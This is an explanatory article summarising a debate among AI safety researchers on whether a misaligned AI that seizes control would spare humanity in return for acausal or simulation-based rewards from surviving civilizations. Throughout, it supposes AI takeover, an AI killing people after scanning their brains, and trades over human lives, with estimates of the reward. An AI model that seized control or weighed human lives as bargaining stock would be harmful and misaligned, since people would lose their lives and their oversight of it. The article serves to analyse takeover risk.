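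The AI also has to decide early whether to spare humans. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that it would sacrifice the most by sparing them during the takeover and just afterwards, when it may not yet be able to predict what distant civilizations would do. If those civilizations know that their decisions can't have affected its early behavior, they have less reason to reward it. Greenblatt thought a binding promise from the civilizations might solve this, if they could make one.

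Another reader suggested that the AI could keep humans alive until it was clever enough to judge the offers, then kill them if none was good enough. The AI would avoid the small loss of leaving them some sunlight forever, but it would still have to accept the early delay and danger. It would also break Matolcsi's terms, because it would be committing itself too late.

### One part in 100 million

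Greenblatt made what he considered a conservative estimate of the reward. He assumed that naturally evolved species keep control of 1% of all worlds and spend a millionth of their resources on saving others from AIs. The total reward would then be one part in 100 million of all resources.

That is about 50 times what the AIs would lose from a year's delay if no aliens were competing with them, so it would make up for a delay of about 50 years. If aliens are competing, it only equals the loss at Matolcsi's upper bound, which leaves nothing to outbid a rival or to offset any doubt about whether the reward will arrive.

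Greenblatt's own guess was that evolved species control about half of all resources rather than 1%, which would make the payment 50 times larger. Soares didn't object to the 1% figure, but he doubted that evolved species would spend a millionth of their resources on saving aliens in general when they could concentrate on species more like themselves. He also doubted that humanity survives in even 1% of the worlds that have branched off from our history in the last 12,000 years.

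Friendly civilizations could offer far less if they settled for copies of people. Greenblatt guessed that running everyone's uploaded mind would take far less than one part in 10²⁵ of the universe. An AI could kill people after scanning their brains, then use the Earth as it liked. But this would defeat the main purpose of Matolcsi's offer, which was to let people go on living.

### Seventy-five coincidences

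Soares thinks the worlds where humanity wins could be far too rare to offer enough reward for sparing humans in the others. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a quantum event with two equally likely outcomes splits the world into two branches, each with half the weight of the original. If humanity needs 75 such events to go its way, the worlds where it survives have a weight of 2⁻⁷⁵, or about 2.6 × 10⁻²³. If the reachable universe contains 10²² stars, the survivors could offer only about a quarter of a star for each world where humanity dies, even if they gave up everything they owned.

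Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of success needn't think it succeeds in 20% of the branches. An engineer who hasn't inspected a bridge might give it an even chance of holding a truck, though the bridge will either hold in almost every branch or collapse in almost every branch. Soares thinks humanity's outcome is probably also the same in almost every branch, because it is settled by how hard AI is to control and how sensibly people and governments respond.

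The figures are less damaging if the AI gives up only the Earth. A quarter of a star like the Sun has more than 80,000 times the mass of the Earth. If the AI cares only about the amount of matter, survivors as rare as this could compensate it for losing the planet with about one part in 80,000 of what they own. But they couldn't compensate it for a year's delay, which would lose the AI trillions of times more than they could offer.

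Matolcsi asked why only branches that split off now should count, since a civilization that split off from ours 200 years ago could also offer rewards if it too had been afraid of its AIs. Soares agreed that 75 coincidences starting 50 years ago would very likely be enough, because quantum events can change who is born. But people in a branch that split off earlier have less in common with us and more doomed worlds to rescue.

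He later explained that the 2⁻⁷⁵ claim was meant for an extreme case, in which people can already hear an AI's self-replicating factories coming towards them. His best guess was that, if Earth is in fact doomed, saving it would have taken more than 75 coincidences even from its position in 2024, but he hadn't worked this out in detail. He chose 75 because, at a probability of roughly 2⁻⁷⁵, the chance of getting a whole universe becomes too little to trade for a star.

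Greenblatt used Soares's career to argue that the true figure must be much higher. Suppose the risk of an AI takeover would be one in 10 billion higher if Soares had never been born. His birth depended on a little quantum randomness decades ago, so that randomness changed the risk by trillions of times more than 2⁻⁷⁵. Even a change in the weather ten years ago that kept him healthy for an extra week of work would reduce the risk by about one in 10 trillion.

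Greenblatt admitted the argument was messy, because it averages over worlds where Soares's work matters and worlds where it doesn't. The average would be one in 10 billion if Soares had a one-in-ten chance of saving humanity in one world in a billion and made no difference in the rest. So nearly all the worlds where humanity loses could still be as hopeless as Soares suggests. Greenblatt's argument shows that someone who works on AI safety can't think every possible world is so firmly settled. Soares didn't think that, and said his choices matter in the worlds that aren't settled.

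The rewards can be too small even if survival is far more likely than 2⁻⁷⁵. If each surviving civilization offers a millionth of its universe, the rewards make up for a year's delay only if at least one world in 5,000 survives, or about one in 100 if aliens are competing for the same galaxies.

### Finding the right AI to pay

The survivors must also offer an AI something it wants. One reader argued this was impossible. If it takes 100 bits to specify which misaligned AI humans have built, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities, and the simulators would have to simulate each one and give it 10 planets. He took 2¹⁰⁰ to be about 10³³, for a total of 10³⁴ planets. The Earth has about 10⁵⁰ atoms and the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ protons, so there isn't enough matter for that many planets.

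The total is about 1.3 × 10³¹ planets, because 2¹⁰⁰ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. By his own figures, that is still roughly 13 times too many. He went on to say that if the simulators used up the whole universe on 10²⁹ simulations, an AI would have only a 0.0001 chance of being in one. The correction matters more here, because it raises that chance to about 0.07. Sparing humans would then gain the AI about 0.7 planets on average and lose it about 0.9, so killing them would still be slightly better for the AI.

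Matolcsi answered that each successful civilization can reward one AI chosen at random, with the same odds that it would arise in reality, instead of rewarding every possible AI. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely kinds of AI, and humanity succeeds in half of all worlds. Paperclippers take over one failed world in 1,000 and give up a planet in each. One successful world in 1,000 picks the paperclipper and gives it 10 planets. The paperclipper therefore gains 10 planets for each one it gives up, and the ratio would be the same with 2¹⁰⁰ kinds of AI.

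A footnote in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* suggests that successful humans could choose accurately by simulating how such AIs come to exist. Matolcsi worried that he might have the acausal version of this argument wrong, in which case he would fall back on the version that uses simulations. In that version, an AI only needs to think that it might be in a simulation. It doesn't need to know whether anyone has thought of its particular goal.

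Soares didn't believe the survivors could get the odds right. He compared their task to guessing the positions of gas particles that were once squeezed into the corner of a chamber and have since spread out. Plausible arrangements are easy to describe, but almost none of them would return to the corner if time ran backwards. Similarly, the survivors could invent any number of plausible AIs that hardly ever arise in reality. If they spread their guesses over a million times as many AIs as really occur, only about one payment in a million would go to an AI that had given up a planet.

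Matolcsi replied with a story about two AIs. One wants paperclips and lives in base reality, and the other wants corkscrews and lives in a simulation run by aliens. God tells both that they are the only two AIs, and that the simulated AI will get 10 real planets if it gives up one simulated planet. Since neither AI can tell which it is, Matolcsi expected both to give up a planet. The aliens would have changed what the paperclip AI did without guessing that it wanted paperclips.

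Soares thought the story cheated by having God say there were only two AIs. Without God's help, an AI would have to consider the vast number of AIs that simulators might have created instead, and would therefore be almost certain that it was real.

Matolcsi proposed a $100 bet, to be decided by judges he and Soares both trusted. The bet never took place because Soares changed his mind while they were working out the details. He accepted that simulators could be very unsure which AI to simulate without their simulations being rare, since the simulations run in an ordinary branch with plenty of weight. He also accepted that the simulators might not need to guess, because they could wait until a species in their own part of space was about to launch a misaligned AI and use that AI as their sample. He thought misaligned AIs should accept the trade even if the simulators guessed poorly, as long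 as the simulations were convincing.

Another commenter objected that most simulations would not be convincing, so an AI that noticed nothing odd should conclude that it was probably real. Soares agreed that fooling a superintelligence might be quite hard, and that simulators who couldn't do it would have far less to bargain with. But this problem wouldn't affect simulators who watched a real species, since they wouldn't have to invent a world.

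Soares still thought that if anything of humanity survived, it would probably be because an AI had traded it to aliens. An AI might record people's brains before killing them, in case it later met aliens who would give it something for the copies. Some aliens might give those people a pleasant life, and others might want them for reasons humans would find strange or horrible. Soares thought "the AI kills us all" was still a fair description of this. He had given up the objection that simulators couldn't identify the right AIs, but he hadn't accepted that simulators would offer those AIs enough, or that they would ask for what humans want in return.

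### Whether the winners would pay

Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, compared Matolcsi's promise to a child's vow to buy comic books. If he is right that a promise made today can't bind the winners, an AI can't be sure they will pay. On Greenblatt's estimate, with no competing aliens and a year's delay, the AI should still spare humans if it thinks there is more than a 2% chance that the winners will pay. With competing aliens and the largest loss Matolcsi allows, even slight doubt is enough to make it refuse.

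In the discussion of *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Anthony DiGiovanni asked Wei Dai why he expected his future self to follow updateless decision theory if promises aren't binding. The theory recommends paying the $5 in counterfactual mugging even after losing the coin toss, and a civilization that has survived is in a similar position. Giving up planets to help the doomed worlds was a good policy while the civilization might have been in one of them, but now it would only lose the planets.

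Wei Dai answered that he no longer fully endorsed the theory, because it has many unsolved problems. His future self would follow it only if it still seemed right to him, whatever he had promised earlier. The same presumably applies to paying AIs, so a civilization that no longer believes in the theory probably won't keep an old promise to pay them.

DiGiovanni said that he cares only about the real world and saw no independent reason to act as though he cared about worlds that don't exist. People like him would have no reason to give anything up for the sake of a world that might have existed but didn't. But if the many-worlds interpretation is correct, the people in other branches are as real as the winners, so this view doesn't justify the winners in refusing to give something up to save them.

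Soares suspected that the winners would find a better use for their planets. He guessed that one big universe is more than twice as much fun as two small ones, just as two people can have more fun together than in separate rooms. Another reader objected that this stops being true for large numbers of people, since a trillion people already have all the company they could want.

Matolcsi mainly replied that the scheme doesn't need most of the winners to agree. If individuals can spend their own share as they like, a small minority can provide the resources, and he had a low opinion of a future that would forbid this. He added that anyone who warns that AI will probably kill people's children should admit it if they wouldn't give up a billionth of the future's resources to save those children.

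### Insuring against failure

Greenblatt suggested that civilizations could insure each other. In this scenario, many species are about to build advanced AI and don't know whether they will keep control of it. They all want to survive, so each would agree to spend a thousandth of its resources, if it keeps control, on rewarding AIs that took over from other species but spared them. Since the species can't communicate, this would be an acausal trade.

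Greenblatt thought this should appeal even to someone as pessimistic as Soares. He took Soares's estimate of the risk to be about 85%, and argued that even if things went badly, more than one in 1,000 of the species that look about as competent as ours should survive. If exactly one in 1,000 did, and each gave a thousandth of its universe, the reward for each failed world would be about a millionth of a universe. That is 100 times the largest loss Matolcsi allows for a year's delay.

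Soares compared humanity to a lifelong smoker with a tumor the size of a grapefruit who wants to join a health insurance pool. The other members would have to decide whether to admit him without considering how likely he is to need the money. Soares thought competent civilizations would distrust this condition as they would a contract that becomes void if you read the fine print. They could find better insurance, such as rewarding the particular AI that a few reckless people in their own world might have launched. A doomed civilization might still get help, but as charity rather than insurance.

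Greenblatt replied that the smoker would have wanted to join at the age of ten, before he started smoking, and that people buy life insurance early for this reason. The pool also doesn't need to attract civilizations that are obviously more competent than ours. By Soares's own estimate, humanity has about a 15% chance of being one of the survivors and having to contribute.

Another participant thought a civilization's competence mattered less than Soares claimed, because the friendly AI it might have built would be the one making the deal. That AI could ignore whether its makers had been competent enough to succeed, much as a person can ignore a digit of pi they haven't looked up.

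Soares's better objection was that the members might nearly all fail together. Suppose there are 1,000 civilizations in the pool and each has a 15% chance of success. If their chances are independent, about 150 survive and can reward AIs for sparing the other 850. If they all depend on the same fact about how hard AI is to control, there is a 15% chance that they all succeed and need no insurance, and an 85% chance that they all fail and none can provide it. Soares thought the problem could well be one that a much wiser species would solve but species like ours are nowhere near solving.

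In May 2025, someone on the forum where Matolcsi had published his proposal asked whether civilizations should randomize, given that one survivor can rescue the others. This might help if they would otherwise all fail in the same way. Suppose there are ten possible ways to make AI safe, and only one works. If every civilization chooses the most promising one, which has a 15% chance of working, there is an 85% chance that they all die. If each picks at random, about a tenth of them will survive and can offer AIs rewards for sparing the rest. But randomizing doesn't help if none of the ten works, which is closer to what Soares feared. Each civilization would also have to lower its own chance of success from 15% to 10% and trust the others to rescue it.

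Soares used smaller figures when he restated the proposal. He supposed that one civilization in 1,000 survives and spends a millionth of its resources on the reward, and that distance, the overhead of the deal and competing offers reduce this by another factor of 1,000. The reward is then a trillionth of a universe. The table compares the estimates, assuming that an AI counts only the resources it loses.

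| Who pays | Payment per failed world, as a share of a universe | Does it cover the loss of one planet? | A year's delay without competing aliens? | A year's delay at Matolcsi's upper bound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance pool, Greenblatt's figures | 1 in a million | Yes | Yes, 5,000 times over | Yes, 100 times over |
| All evolved species, Greenblatt's estimate | 1 in 100 million | Yes | Yes, 50 times over | Only just |
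| Insurance pool, Soares's figures | 1 in a trillion | Yes | No, 200 times too small | No, 10,000 times too small |
| Survivors 75 coincidences away, giving everything | 2.6 × 10⁻²³ | Yes | No | No |

All four estimated rewards are large enough to make up for the loss of one planet, so the case for sparing humans depends much more on how long they would delay the AI, and how much danger they would pose to it, than on the value of the Earth. An AI that was going to spend a year on other preparations anyway, and had nothing to fear from humans, might accept even the smallest of these rewards. An AI that expected to lose a year by sparing humans would need a reward closer to Greenblatt's figures.

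Even a large enough reward might not get humans what they want. Soares doubted that aliens about as competent as us would know what to ask for. For instance, they might have the AI give each person complete freedom and a supply of wishes, which he thought many people wouldn't survive.

Greenblatt guessed that insurance of this kind had about a 35% chance of mattering, or 20% if Soares was right about how likely humanity is to fail, provided that charity hadn't already done most of what was possible. The participant who brought up the friendly AI put the chance that it would save a substantial part of humanity at about 30%, if nothing that took fewer resources had already done so. Both were guessing about bargains that nobody has observed. Greenblatt agreed with Soares that civilizations elsewhere were more likely to save humans out of kindness than as part of a trade.
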